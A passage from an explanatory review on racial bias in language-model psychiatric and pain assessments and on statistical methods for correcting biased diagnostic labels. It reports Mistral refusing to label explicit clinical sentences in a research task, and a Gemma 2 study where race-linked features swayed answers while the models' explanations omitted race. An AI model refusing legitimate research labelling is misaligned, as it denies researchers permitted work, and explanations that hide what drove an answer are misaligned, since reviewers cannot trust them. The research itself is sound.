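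The reply format probably exaggerated the effect too. A model that must name one diagnosis turns a slight preference into a definite answer, much as a cut-off does. The researchers' low temperature setting, 0.1, would have added to the exaggeration. Suppose a model gives depression a probability of 55 per cent for one patient and 45 per cent for another, with the remainder on a single alternative diagnosis. If it chose between the two diagnoses in one step at this temperature, it would answer "depression" about 88 per cent of the time for the first patient and 12 per cent for the second.

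The results also don't match psychiatrists' errors. Clinicians in the studies described earlier gave too little weight to mood symptoms in Black patients, whereas these models diagnosed a mood disorder more often in Black patients. The two findings are compatible because the main alternative to a mood disorder here was anorexia, not schizophrenia. McCalla and colleagues mention the stereotype of anorexia as an illness of affluent white girls, which could make a model more likely to diagnose depression in everyone else. But the stereotype explains only part of the results, because the models diagnosed anorexia in 46 per cent of Asian patients and 25 per cent of white patients, and more often in men than in women.

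### A large audit that found almost nothing

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 models in 24 configurations, for example with extended reasoning switched on or off. Pain, like psychosis, has no objective marker, and clinicians tend to undertreat it in Black patients. The models rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give an opioid. A clinical expert wrote 50 of the cases, and Young and Matthews drafted the other six with a language model. Some versions stated the patient's race, and others only implied it through a name.

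None of the 1,386 comparisons with a white male patient remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. On the expert's cases, 237 of the 238 differences in pain ratings were demonstrably smaller than a quarter of a point. Six differences were significant when Young and Matthews corrected only for the tests within one model, all favouring Black patients. The opioid results were less precise, and for 9 of 238 comparisons the data could not rule out a difference of ten percentage points in how often a model offered the drug.

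The audit also measured how often a model changed its answer when asked the same question again, which Young and Matthews call the noise floor. Changing the patient's identity altered answers more often than repeating the question did, but only by a median of half a percentage point. Without this baseline, a researcher could mistake random variation for bias.

Using two names for each group also helped. One model, Gemma 3, seemed to rate the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of white men, but nearly all of the difference came from one of the two white men's names, Greg Baker. If the study had used only that name, it might have reported the effect of one name as a racial difference.

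The choice of model affected the answers far more than the patient's race did. For the same white male patients, one model recommended the high opioid dose in 6 per cent of answers and another in 93 per cent. Two copies of Gemma 3, one compressed to run on a local computer and the other served online, differed by about 25 percentage points on this measure. A hospital therefore can't rely on an audit of a different configuration from the one it uses, even if the model is the same.

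The two experiments' results differ partly because race had less chance to affect the answers in the pain cases. The expert intended all 50 cases to end with a low dose of an opioid, and 9 of the 17 model configurations that answered them offered the drug to white men at least 95 per cent of the time. McCalla and colleagues likewise found no racial difference in their clear cases. Schizophrenia is hard to distinguish from mania, so the null result on pain is weak evidence about whether race affects that diagnosis. Despite its problems, the eating-disorder study is closer to schizophrenia diagnosis in this respect.

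Earlier research was just as mixed. The review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* covers 11 studies of racial bias, several of them on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one study, GPT-3.5 invented parts of patients' histories and skewed diagnoses by race. Another found no significant racial difference in the accuracy of GPT-4's diagnoses.

An even older method compared word vectors, lists of numbers that place words close together if people use them in similar contexts. In *Artificial Intelligence in mental health and the biases of language based models*, the diagnosis closest to "African_american" was schizoaffective disorder, while the closest to "Black" was bipolar disorder. Both similarities were weak. Because the closest diagnosis changed with the choice of synonym, this result is poor evidence of how a model would diagnose anyone.

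### Judgments already in the note

Young and Matthews found the other route by accident. In a pilot, their vignettes included the patient's own pain rating, and the four models repeated that number in 61 to 100 per cent of their answers. The researchers removed the ratings because a model that copies a number isn't assessing the patient, but in a hospital, the judgments stay in the notes.

*Bias Detection in Emergency Psychiatry* (Valentine, Lepow and colleagues, 2026) examines how clinicians' wording relates to diagnosis. It uses the first emergency psychiatric notes of 29,005 patients at a large American medical centre, written between 2012 and 2023. Of these patients, 8,114 were diagnosed with schizophrenia or another psychotic disorder, and the rest with anxiety, depression, bipolar disorder or a trauma-related disorder. A language model, Mistral 7B, labelled each sentence in the notes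 as negative, neutral or positive from the point of view of a patient reading it. The paper uses the share of negative sentences as a sign of how much bias the patient had been exposed to.

That share averaged 28 per cent in the notes of patients with a schizophrenia-spectrum diagnosis and 22 per cent in those of other patients. It remained a strong predictor of the diagnosis after adjustment for age, sex, race, income and past diagnoses. Black patients were significantly more likely than white patients to receive the diagnosis (reported odds ratio 1.10, interval 1.05 to 1.15), but this association was no longer significant once the analysis included the wording measure.

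Thirty-six per cent of Black patients received the diagnosis, compared with 21 per cent of white patients. Negative wording in the notes can't account for this gap, because it differed too little by race. Race explained only about 0.2 per cent of the variation in the share of negative sentences. Black patients' notes contained fewer negative sentences than average, and the share was slightly higher only because the notes were shorter.

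The way the researchers set up the analysis probably explains this. They let the effect of negative wording vary with race, and it was stronger for Black patients. In a model of this kind, the separate figure for race describes only patients whose notes contain no negative sentences, unless the researchers first centre the measure of negative wording on its average, which they don't mention doing. So the analysis still found a racial gap, which was not clear among patients with wholly neutral or positive notes but widened as the wording became more negative.

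The reported odds ratios may also be mislabeled. The paper calls its models logistic regressions, but the fit statistics are those of ordinary linear regression, and the coefficients are consistent with that. If the models are linear, the 1.10 is not an odds ratio and corresponds to a difference of about ten percentage points. The odds ratio between Black and white patients, calculated from the raw counts, is 2.1.

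Negative wording in notes may reflect how sick a patient is rather than the clinician's bias. Valentine and colleagues reply that Mistral refused to label the most explicit sentences, such as those about self-harm or assault, so the measure may have left out the worst symptoms. This reply is weak because fewer than 1 per cent of all sentences lacked a label, most of those were irrelevant text, and the researchers ran the refused sentences through the model again. Their definition of negative language also includes remarks on poor insight and poor self-care, which can be accurate descriptions of someone with schizophrenia.

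Their second reply is better. If clinicians perceive symptoms as more severe in Black patients, the severity recorded in the notes is partly a product of bias, and adjusting for it would hide some of what the researchers want to measure. But this only shows that bias can't be separated from illness using the notes. Deciding on a diagnosis of schizophrenia may also lead a clinician to write a more negative note.

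The sentence labels are unreliable. Two of the researchers checked 30 sentences for each label. Mistral identified 70 per cent of the negative sentences, and 78 per cent of the sentences it labelled negative were negative. With so few sentences, either figure could easily be off by 15 percentage points. The researchers didn't report whether Mistral made more mistakes with notes about Black patients. If it did, the measure of bias would itself contain group-dependent label error.

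### Changing only the wording

An experiment can hold severity constant by describing the same patient in different words. *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models this way, using notes on patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. Clinical experts wrote a neutral note for each condition, then reworded up to 21 phrases to doubt, blame or disparage the patient. For example, a patient who "still has 10/10 pain" became one who "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'". Vital signs and test results stayed the same. Each model chose among four treatment plans, which the researchers scored from 0 for the most dismissive to 100 for the most comprehensive.

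All nine models tended to choose less intensive care after reading the stigmatising notes. Changing a single phrase produced a significant shift, and changing more phrases produced a larger one. The wording had a much bigger effect than the patient's race, sex, age or name. Expressions of doubt changed the models' treatment choices the most.

Some of the substitutions changed the facts as well as the tone. In one pair, a patient who "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" became one who "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early". A doctor might reasonably prescribe differently after reading the second version. Some of the effect may therefore be a sensible response to new information, but this doesn't undermine the whole result, because other pairs differ only in attitude.

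Huang and colleagues also tried two remedies on the model that was most affected in each condition. Letting the model reason at length before answering reduced the effect but did not remove it. Asking it to first rewrite the note in neutral language worked less well.

The study included no psychiatric condition, but its finding about doubt is relevant to schizophrenia because Eack and colleagues linked that diagnosis to interviewers' distrust of patients. Words such as "claims" and "insists" may reveal a psychiatrist's distrust even in a chart without a rating of trust. A language model that reads the note could then pick up that distrust, even if it isn't given the patient's race.

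In an emergency-triage study that Young and Matthews cite, models similarly changed patients' priority in harmful ways when given information about psychiatric history, homelessness or drug use, but not when given information about race.

### Looking for race inside a model

If race affects a model's answer, researchers may be able to find the model's representation of race and switch it off. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, tried this with a sparse autoencoder. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and each number usually helps represent many ideas. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild those lists from a large set of features (about 16,000 in this study), only a few of which are active at a time. Because so few are active, a feature often corresponds to something a person can recognise.

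Ahsan and Wallace ran hospital discharge summaries through two versions of Google's Gemma 2 and looked for the features inside each model that best predicted whether a patient was Black or white. The top feature in each model responded to phrases such as "African American", but also to mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and prison. On its own, this feature distinguished Black from white patients with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger, although only 4.3 per cent of the notes mentioned race.

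To test whether the feature affected the model's answers, the researchers artificially raised its activity while the model read summaries of hospital stays, then asked whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Raising the features for white patients had almost no effect. The models also had to explain their answers. None of the explanations mentioned race, so a clinician checking them for racial bias would have found nothing wrong. In one example, the model cited the patient's stress and anxiety instead.

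The experiment can't fully separate race from violence, because the same feature responds to both. Raising that feature may have had some of the same effect as mentioning a gunshot wound in the notes. Still, it is concerning that the model represents race and violence together.

Switching off the feature helped with a simple task. When Ahsan and Wallace asked the smaller model to invent patients with cocaine abuse, 88 per cent of them were Black. The share fell to 64 per cent when they told the model to avoid stereotypes, and to 46 per cent when they switched off the feature. But with real patient notes and pain cases, switching off all the features related to race changed the models' scores by less than 3 per cent. A plain instruction not to make assumptions based on race did better in four of five tasks and overcorrected in the fifth. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in complicated cases,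 a model may spread information about race across many features and mix it with clinical ideas. Developers might be unable to remove the information about race without also removing medical knowledge.

### How old the models are

These experiments cover several generations of models, and the tasks changed along with the models.

| Study | Models | Date |
|---|---|---|
| *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* | Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, a medical Llama 3 | Published June 2025 |
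| Ahsan and Wallace | Gemma 2, from 2024 | Published 2025 |
| McCalla and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4 and six others | Tested October 2025 and February 2026 |
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and six others | Published May 2026 |
| Young and Matthews | GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 13 others | Tested November 2026 |

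None of these studies tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026. McCalla and colleagues chose widely used, lower-cost models. They left out GPT-5, which was already out, only because they had built their data collection around the previous generation of GPT and did not update it in time. Anthropic had retired both Claude versions in the study before the follow-up check. Young and Matthews included some very recent models, but mostly small or inexpensive ones.

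Young and Matthews think that newer training methods have removed the most direct forms of racial bias, at least in short and simple tasks. This is plausible, since GPT-3 treated patients in the same pain vignettes differently by race. But the large racial differences came from an ambiguous task and the null result from a clearer one, so the apparent improvement could be due to the task rather than the training. Running McCalla and colleagues' ambiguous vignettes on current models would help to test this. Wording still affected the models in the wording experiment, most of which date from late 2025 and early 2026.

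### What a vignette test can prove

A model is sensitive to race if changing only the patient's race changes its diagnosis more often than repeating the same question does. This test doesn't show which diagnosis is wrong. In McCalla and colleagues' published example of an ambiguous case, the patient has lost weight after a stressful event, has withdrawn from other people and denies any preoccupation with food. Depression seems a better diagnosis than anorexia, so a switch from anorexia to depression may be a correction. A change can also be defensible if the illness really is more common in one group and the history leaves the diagnosis open.

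A model can misdiagnose patients even if its answer stays the same when their race is changed. In the earlier invented example, clinicians should have diagnosed schizophrenia above a score of 60 but used a threshold of 40 for one group. A model that applied the threshold of 40 to everyone would pass any test that swapped the patient's race, but it would misdiagnose every patient who scored between 40 and 60.

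A model can also pass the test and still make more errors in one group. The test checks whether the model gives the same answer to the same note when only the patient's race changes, but a hospital's clinicians don't write the same notes about both groups.

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 patients with bipolar disorder who hear voices only when manic. Clinicians wrongly write that the voices continue between episodes for 40 patients in group A and 10 in group B. A model that ignores race and treats every note as accurate will diagnose schizophrenia in those 40 patients in group A and 10 in group B. Changing the stated race in any of the 200 notes would not change the model's diagnosis. The Cincinnati interviewers made this kind of mistake when they recorded fewer periods of recovery in Black men than the blinded experts did.

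A vignette test is more informative if its cases are designed to have a correct diagnosis, because researchers can then count wrong answers as well as changed ones. *Comparing Generative Artificial Intelligence and Mental Health Professionals for Clinical Decision-Making* (Wislocki, Sami and colleagues, 2025) studied whether a history of trauma distracts from a patient's actual illness. Its vignettes described people with obsessive-compulsive disorder or a substance use disorder. In some versions the person had been through a trauma, but only after the symptoms began, and nothing in the case justified a diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder.

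They gave the vignettes to 232 mental health professionals and, in January 2025, to four models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The trauma swayed the models somewhat, but generally less than it swayed the professionals. In the obsessive-compulsive cases, the models chose the correct diagnosis more often than the professionals did. The study did not vary race, but it is evidence that language models can do better than clinicians on the same case.

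Researchers could adapt this design to schizophrenia by writing histories in which the voices occur only during mania and varying the patient's race. Every diagnosis of schizophrenia would be a false positive, so the test would estimate a_g for each group, at least for patients with complete and accurate histories. Testing the effect of clinicians' notes would require real interviews. A model could diagnose each patient once from the full transcript and once from the note the clinician wrote afterwards. If its diagnosis was bipolar disorder from the transcript but schizophrenia from the note more often for Black patients, the notes would be a source of the bias.

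## Correcting labels from estimated error rates

A developer who knows how often clinicians make each kind of mistake can correct a group's recorded rate of schizophrenia without knowing which patients they misdiagnosed. Solving the earlier equation for the true rate gives

p_g = (recorded rate − a_g) / (1 − a_g − b_g).

Clinicians would record schizophrenia at the rate a_g even if nobody in the group had it, so the formula first subtracts a_g. It then divides by 1 − a_g − b_g, the difference between the probability of diagnosis for a person with the disorder and for a person without it. In the two invented groups from the start, clinicians recorded schizophrenia in 30.5 and 41 per cent of patients. The corrected rates are (0.305 − 0.05)/0.85 and (0.41 − 0.20)/0.70, which both equal 0.30.

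The same formula corrects a model's predictions if the error rates are the same for everyone in a group. In the example based on the Cincinnati figures, the model predicted 0.54 for a patient in group A and 0.43 for a patient in group B, and the formula corrects both to 0.40.

A corrected rate below 0 or above 1 is a sign that at least one of the error rates is wrong. For instance, if clinicians diagnose schizophrenia in only 15 per cent of a large group and miss few cases, they can't be giving false diagnoses to 20 per cent of the people in the group who don't have it.

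### Changing the penalty

A developer can also make the correction during training. The ordinary penalty is c₁ = −log q if the chart records schizophrenia and c₀ = −log(1 − q) if it doesn't. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, looked for replacement penalties, C₁ and C₀, whose average over the label errors equals the penalty for the true label. The chart of a patient with schizophrenia is right with probability 1 − b and wrong with probability b, and the average penalty should come to c₁. For a patient without schizophrenia it should come to c₀. This gives two equations:

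(1 − b)C₁ + bC₀ = c₁

aC₁ + (1 − a)C₀ = c₀.

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − a and the second by b, then subtracting, removes C₀ and leaves C₁. A similar step gives C₀:

C₁ = [(1 − a)c₁ − bc₀] / (1 − a − b)

C₀ = [(1 − b)c₀ − ac₁] / (1 − a − b).

The correction is easiest to follow when clinicians never miss a case, so b = 0. Suppose a = 0.20, and consider 100 similar patients without schizophrenia. Clinicians record schizophrenia in 20 of them, so the total penalty in ordinary training is 20c₁ + 80c₀, whereas with the true labels it would be 100c₀. The replacement penalties are C₁ = c₁ and C₀ = (c₀ − 0.2c₁)/0.8. With these, the 20 false diagnoses contribute 20c₁ and the 80 correct charts contribute 100c₀ − 20c₁. The total is 100c₀, the same as with the true labels, and calculating it doesn't require knowing which diagnoses are false.

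Wang and colleagues extended this to group-dependent error by giving each patient the penalties calculated from their own group's a_g and b_g.

One drawback of the correction is that the replacement penalty can fall without limit. If a patient's chart records no schizophrenia, the penalty in this example is −0.44 at a prediction of 0.10 and −1.14 at 0.01, and it keeps falling as the prediction approaches zero. Among many similar patients, the penalties for those with false diagnoses stop the total from falling indefinitely. But a neural network that can distinguish individual patients could lower its total penalty by predicting almost zero for everyone whose chart is negative. Dividing by 1 − a − b also magnifies chance variation, so a developer needs more records as the error rates rise.

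Natarajan and colleagues offer a simpler method for developers who only want a yes-or-no answer. A true probability of one half corresponds to a recorded probability of (1 + a − b)/2, so the developer only needs to move the cut-off to that value. With the Cincinnati-based rates, the cut-off would be 0.62 in group A and about 0.53 in group B. The developer can get the same effect by weighting mistakes on positive and negative labels differently during training.

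### Forward and backward correction

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extended these corrections to neural networks and to any number of classes. They put the error rates into a matrix with a row for each true class and a column for each recorded one. For schizophrenia it looks like this:

| | Recorded as having schizophrenia | Recorded as not having it |
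|---|---|---|
| Has schizophrenia | 1 − b | b |
| Does not have it | a | 1 − a |

A matrix for schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder, bipolar disorder and depression would have four rows and four columns. Each row must add up to 1, so the developer would need twelve error rates for every group.

Backward correction multiplies the ordinary penalties by the inverse of this matrix. With two classes, this produces exactly the C₁ and C₀ above.

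Forward correction keeps the ordinary penalties but changes the prediction they apply to. The network estimates q, the probability that the patient has schizophrenia, and the software converts q into the probability of a recorded diagnosis, q(1 − b) + (1 − q)a. Training compares only the converted probability with the chart. In group A, if the network gives a patient the correct probability of 0.40, the converted probability is 0.54. This matches how often clinicians diagnose such patients, so training does not push q higher on average. After training, the developer removes the conversion and uses q.

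In theory, backward correction has the stronger guarantee, because its average penalty is right for every prediction. Forward correction guarantees only that the best possible prediction is the same as with true labels. But forward correction usually did better in Patrini and colleagues' experiments, and it avoids inverting the matrix. The table gives its accuracy at the highest error levels they tried. In the film reviews, they flipped 40 per cent of the labels in one class and 5 per cent in the other. In the pictures, they changed 60 per cent of the labels in each affected class.

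| Task | No correction | Error rates known | Error rates estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, recurrent network | 71.4% | 84.7% | 84.2% |
| Film reviews, simpler network | 58.1% | 80.9% | 73.0% |
| Handwritten digits | 53.0% | 97.3% | 64.9% |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 57.6% | 84.5% | 74.8% |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 17.1% | 68.4% | 15.9% |

With the true error rates, the correction recovered a lot of accuracy in every task. With estimated rates the gains were smaller, and in the last row there was no gain. Patrini and colleagues call the estimate the bottleneck, and *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) uses the same word to describe most existing methods' need to know the error rates. Wang and colleagues adapted that paper's method to need only the sum of a_g and b_g for each group. But the simple version assumes that half of each group is truly positive. Otherwise the developer must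 also know the true share of positives in each group, or tune a setting that depends on it.

### Estimating errors from the clearest cases

Natarajan and colleagues chose their error rates by trying several values and keeping those that gave the best accuracy on held-out data. The held-out labels contained the same errors as the training labels. With biased diagnoses, this procedure would select the rates that made the model agree best with the diagnoses in the charts.

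Patrini and colleagues instead estimate the rates from cases whose true class is certain. The reasoning starts from the equation for the probability a model learns,

P(L=1 | x) = a + (1 − a − b) P(Y=1 | x).

Since P(Y=1 | x) lies between 0 and 1, the recorded probability can't fall below a or rise above 1 − b. If clinicians diagnose schizophrenia in 6 per cent of the patients who seem least likely to have it and in 92 per cent of those who seem most likely, then a is at most 0.06 and b at most 0.08. If some patients certainly don't have schizophrenia and others certainly do, a and b equal those limits. The developer can then take a to be the lowest prediction of a model trained on the charts, and b to be 1 minus the highest.

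This method can estimate the error rates from charts alone because it assumes that everyone in the group shares the same two rates. The earlier finding that charts alone can't reveal them still holds when the rates can differ between kinds of patient. The assumption is a poor one for schizophrenia, because clinicians are least likely to misdiagnose the patients whose diagnosis is certain.

In the earlier example, among the second group's patients without schizophrenia, clinicians misdiagnosed 45 per cent of those who heard voices but only about 3 per cent of those who did not. The overall false-positive label rate, a_g, was 20 per cent. A developer who treated the patients without voices as the certain cases would estimate a_g at 3 per cent. Even with b_g at its correct value of 0.10, the corrected rate would be 43 per cent, which is further from the true rate of 30 per cent than the recorded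 rate of 41 per cent.

The method can also overestimate the error. On a ward for first psychotic episodes, perhaps no patient has a history long enough to rule out schizophrenia, and even the patients least likely to have it have a 10 per cent chance of it. If the true a_g is 0.05 and clinicians miss no cases, they would diagnose 14.5 per cent of these least likely patients, and the developer would estimate a_g as 0.145. If the true rate of schizophrenia on the ward is 30 per cent, the recorded rate would be 33.5 per cent, and the developer would correct it to 22 per cent.

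Patrini and colleagues acknowledge that their other assumption, that the network models the recorded labels accurately, is hard to justify. The lowest prediction may also be low by chance. To limit this problem, they usually used a prediction near the extreme instead of the most extreme one, but this worked very poorly with 100 classes, possibly because each class had few images.

### Confident learning

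*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes how to find individual labels that conflict with a model's predictions. The developer trains a model on part of the data and uses it to predict the labels of the rest, then repeats this with different parts until every patient has a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on that patient's label.

The developer then sets a threshold for each class. For schizophrenia, it is the average predicted probability of schizophrenia among patients who have that diagnosis in their charts. For "not schizophrenia", it is the average predicted probability of not having it among the other patients. If a chart records schizophrenia but the predicted probability of "not schizophrenia" reaches that class's threshold, the method counts the chart as a likely false positive. It finds likely false negatives in the same way. When a patient reaches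 both thresholds, the method uses the class with the higher probability. The developer puts the counts in a table of true and recorded diagnoses, scales them to match the recorded totals, and uses them to calculate a and b. The developer can then discard the suspect labels and train a new model on the rest.

This method finds some mistakes very well. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 pictures of missiles had the broader label "projectile". But the method assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true class. Wang and colleagues relaxed this assumption by running the method separately for each group, but it still assumes that the chance of an error doesn't depend on a patient's symptoms.

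In the earlier example, clinicians should diagnose schizophrenia above a score of 60 but use a threshold of 40 for group A. They also make random mistakes with 20 per cent of patients. Suppose each group has 1,000 patients, of whom 400 score below 40, 200 between 40 and 60, and 400 above 60.

A model that fits group A's charts predicts schizophrenia with a probability of 0.80 for everyone above 40. Clinicians wrongly diagnosed 160 of the 200 patients between 40 and 60 with schizophrenia. These diagnoses match the model's predictions, so confident learning keeps all 160 labels. The other 40 patients' charts are correct but conflict with the predictions, so the method marks them as errors.

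| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with schizophrenia | 400 | 400 |
| Recorded diagnoses | 560 | 440 |
| Diagnoses after confident learning corrects the suspect labels | 600 | 400 |

The method corrects every label in group B, because all the errors there are random. In group A it removes the random errors but extends the biased ones to every patient of the kind they affect, which widens the gap between the groups from 120 diagnoses to 200. It also estimates group A's false-positive label rate at 20 per cent, when the true rate is 40 per cent.

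Leaving race out of the model would help somewhat if the other features didn't reveal it. The model would then predict 0.50 for patients between 40 and 60 in either group. This reaches neither threshold, so the method would leave their labels unchanged, including the 160 false diagnoses.

Confident learning can find biased errors if clinicians diagnose most patients of every recognisable kind correctly and the features separate ill patients from healthy ones. If the features separate them less well, the method finds errors that don't exist. In the invented clinic with no borderline patients, 750 patients had a 10 per cent chance of schizophrenia and 250 had a 90 per cent chance. Even if every chart there were correct, the method would flag the 75 patients who have schizophrenia despite a low prediction and the 25 who don't despite a high one. It would estimate both error rates at 10 per cent,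 as would the method based on the clearest cases. The charts would look the same at a clinic where the features predicted the illness perfectly and clinicians made random mistakes with one patient in ten.

### Error rates from seventeen patients

A developer can avoid these problems by taking the error rates from a study that diagnosed patients a second time. Suppose that a hospital's records show schizophrenia in 50 per cent of its Black male psychotic patients. The developer sets a_g to 4/17, the share of Black men with mood disorders to whom Cincinnati's ward psychiatrists gave a schizophrenia-spectrum diagnosis, and sets b_g to zero because the study didn't measure it. The corrected rate is

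(0.50 − 0.235) / (1 − 0.235) = 0.35.

This answer looks useful, but it depends on only 17 men. The table shows how it changes across the 95 per cent interval for the proportion 4 in 17.

| False-positive label rate | Corrected rate of schizophrenia |
|---|---|
| 7% (lower end of the interval) | 46% |
| 24% (4 in 17) | 35% |
| 50% (upper end of the interval) | Almost zero |

So given these data, anywhere from almost none to almost all of the hospital's diagnoses could be right. A larger hospital database would not narrow this range, because the uncertainty comes from the error rate, not the recorded rate.

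Missed cases widen the range further. If clinicians overlooked 10 per cent of real cases, the middle estimate would rise from 35 to 40 per cent. If they overlooked 4 in 17, the corrected rate would be 50 per cent, the same as the recorded rate. The corrected rate also depends on which diagnoses the hospital counts. If its 50 per cent includes schizoaffective disorder, the matching Cincinnati figure is 8 in 17, and the corrected rate drops to 6 per cent.

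Suppose the same hospital records schizophrenia in 30 per cent of its other patients. Correcting that rate with the Cincinnati figure for these patients, 3 in 62, gives 26 per cent, with a range from about 19 to 29. The corrected rate for Black men could be well above or far below that, so the developer wouldn't know which group has more schizophrenia.

Natarajan and colleagues describe their methods as fairly robust to wrong error rates. When they misstated the rates by 0.1 to 0.4, accuracy usually changed little. But they measured accuracy over the whole dataset, with the same error rates for everyone. The correct cut-off depends on a − b, so overstating both rates by the same amount does not change it. Misstating a_g for one group changes the cut-off for that group alone. If the true a_g for Black men is 4/17, a developer who used 7 per cent would flag those with at least a 39 per cent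 chance of schizophrenia, and one who used 50 per cent would flag only those with at least 67 per cent. Either error might barely change overall accuracy if Black men were a small share of the patients.

### Tests with artificial errors

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from experiments in which researchers take labels they believe to be correct, change some of them at rates they choose, and check how well a method corrects for the errors. They can test the results against the original labels, but they also decide what the errors look like.

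Some of the results are weaker evidence for the correction than they seem. Natarajan and colleagues report that one method was 88.5 per cent accurate on a standard test dataset after they flipped 40 per cent of the labels in each class, compared with 90.8 per cent with no labels flipped. But when the error rates are equal, the correct cut-off stays at one half, and they note that their method then reduces to the ordinary, uncorrected algorithm. The experiment therefore shows that random errors do little harm, but it doesn't show that the correction works.

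Wang and colleagues made the label error rates differ between groups, which is closer to the psychiatric problem. The table gives their results for the corrected penalty, along with the largest gap between groups in true-positive or false-positive rates. All the models were also trained to keep that gap small.

| | Unaltered labels | Altered labels, no correction | Corrected, rates known | Corrected, rates estimated |
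|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income data: accuracy | 83.8% | 76.1% | 81.2% | 76.0% |
| Income data: gap | 0.5% | 8.4% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Arrest data, two groups: accuracy | 65.2% | 60.7% | 61.7% | 62.3% |
| Arrest data, two groups: gap | 2.3% | 3.0% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| German credit data: accuracy | 74.5% | 70.5% | 68.5% | 71.5% |
| German credit data: gap | 0.7% | 2.7% | 11.8% | 11.1% |

The correction made the models fairer in the income and arrest data, even with estimated rates. In the credit data, which covers only 1,000 people, it made the gap about four times as wide. Wang and colleagues suspect that the small sample caused this, which is a concern for anyone using data from a few hundred psychiatric patients.

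Wang and colleagues also ran the correction on data to which they had added no errors. In the income data, accuracy fell from 83.8 to 77.0 per cent and the gap grew from 0.5 to 3.5 per cent, probably because confident learning estimated error rates above zero and the correction was then applied to sound labels. In the arrest data, accuracy fell by about two points but the gap narrowed. They suggest that the arrest labels may have contained more human bias to begin with, but nobody can check this because the data contain no better labels.

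Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared six methods that change individual labels. In one set of experiments, they gave members of one group a positive label with a chosen probability, regardless of their true class, which is the same kind of error as a false diagnosis of schizophrenia. They measured accuracy by AUC and fairness mainly by the gap in false-positive rates.

The method that restored the most original labels ranks cases by how strongly a set of models votes against the label, then changes the labels of the most suspicious cases. But the model trained on its corrected labels was hardly better or fairer than one trained on the altered labels. When 10 per cent of labels are wrong, a method that changes nothing already has 90 per cent right, so a method that changes few labels can restore the data to a high overall accuracy while leaving most of the bias in place. A method that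 gave each case the label favoured by its clusters of similar cases produced the fairest models, but they were a good deal less accurate. Fairness in the sense of equal false-positive rates is compatible with poor accuracy, because the rates can be equally high in both groups.

A hybrid method had the best balance. It treats labels as correct if they match the majority in their cluster, trains two different models on those cases, and changes any other label when both models agree. The method would probably fail for the patients between 40 and 60 in group A, because most of the labels in their cluster would be false.

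Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also tried correcting the test labels with the same method they used on the training labels. For three of the six methods, this tended to make the models look more accurate than they were. They chose the "protected" group and the positive class arbitrarily in ordinary datasets, and they warn that the data may therefore not resemble real cases of discrimination.

*GFLC* (Sulaiman and Roy, 2025) presents a newer method that uses a graph linking each case to its ten most similar cases. The method scores each label on how likely it is to need changing. The score rises if the case's neighbours have different labels (weight 0.6), if the model is unsure about the case (0.2), and if changing the label would bring the two groups' recorded rates closer together (0.2). The method changes the highest-scoring labels until each group's rate is within about 5 per cent of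 the overall rate.

They tested it on a million bank account applications, about 1.15 per cent of which were fraudulent. They flipped labels only for applicants aged 50 and over, and compared the resulting model's AUC with that of an earlier fairness-aware method.

| Labels flipped in the older group | Graph-based method | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.874 | 0.813 |
| 10% | 0.843 | 0.783 |
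| 20% | 0.799 | 0.752 |

The graph-based method also kept the groups' predicted rates of fraud almost equal. But Sulaiman and Roy ran their own method with one fixed set of settings and averaged the earlier method's results over 50 random sets, some of which were probably bad. They did not report results for a model with no correction, and they used only one dataset.

In these experiments, the researchers flipped labels at random within each class and group, so an altered label was no more likely in a difficult case than in an easy one. The Cincinnati clinicians, by contrast, seem to have given less weight to one symptom in one group. Patrini and colleagues also tested their corrections on real labeling errors, in a million photographs of clothing. Both corrections beat ordinary training, but the researchers estimated the error rates from 50,000 pictures that also had carefully checked labels.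 The psychiatric equivalent would be a reference sample of patients whose diagnoses had also been carefully checked.

Sulaiman and Roy's experiment also used data on which a method that pushes older and younger applicants' fraud rates together is bound to do well. Before flipping any labels, they shuffled the applicants' age groups at random, which made fraud equally common in both. They then flipped 5 per cent of the older group's labels, which raised its recorded fraud rate to about 6 per cent, roughly five times the true rate. At a hospital where schizophrenia really was more common in one group, such a method would change correct diagnoses.

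## Correcting labels by assuming equal rates across groups

A developer who doesn't trust an error rate based on seventeen men can estimate one without rediagnosing any patients, by assuming that schizophrenia is equally common among psychotic patients in each group. Suppose a hospital's records show schizophrenia in 50 per cent of one group of psychotic patients and 30 per cent of another. If the true rate is 30 per cent in both groups and clinicians miss no cases, then the first group's false-positive label rate must be (0.50 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30), or about 29 per cent.

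Most methods of this kind train the model to satisfy a fairness condition and rely on that to undo the bias, without calculating the error rate. Demographic parity requires the model to flag the same share of each group. Equal opportunity requires it to flag the same share of the people in each group who have the disorder. Equalised odds requires equal opportunity and also equal false-alarm rates, so the model must flag the same share of the people in each group who don't have the disorder.

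A perfect model always satisfies equal detection, because it flags every case in every group, but it satisfies equal flagging only if the disorder is equally common in every group.

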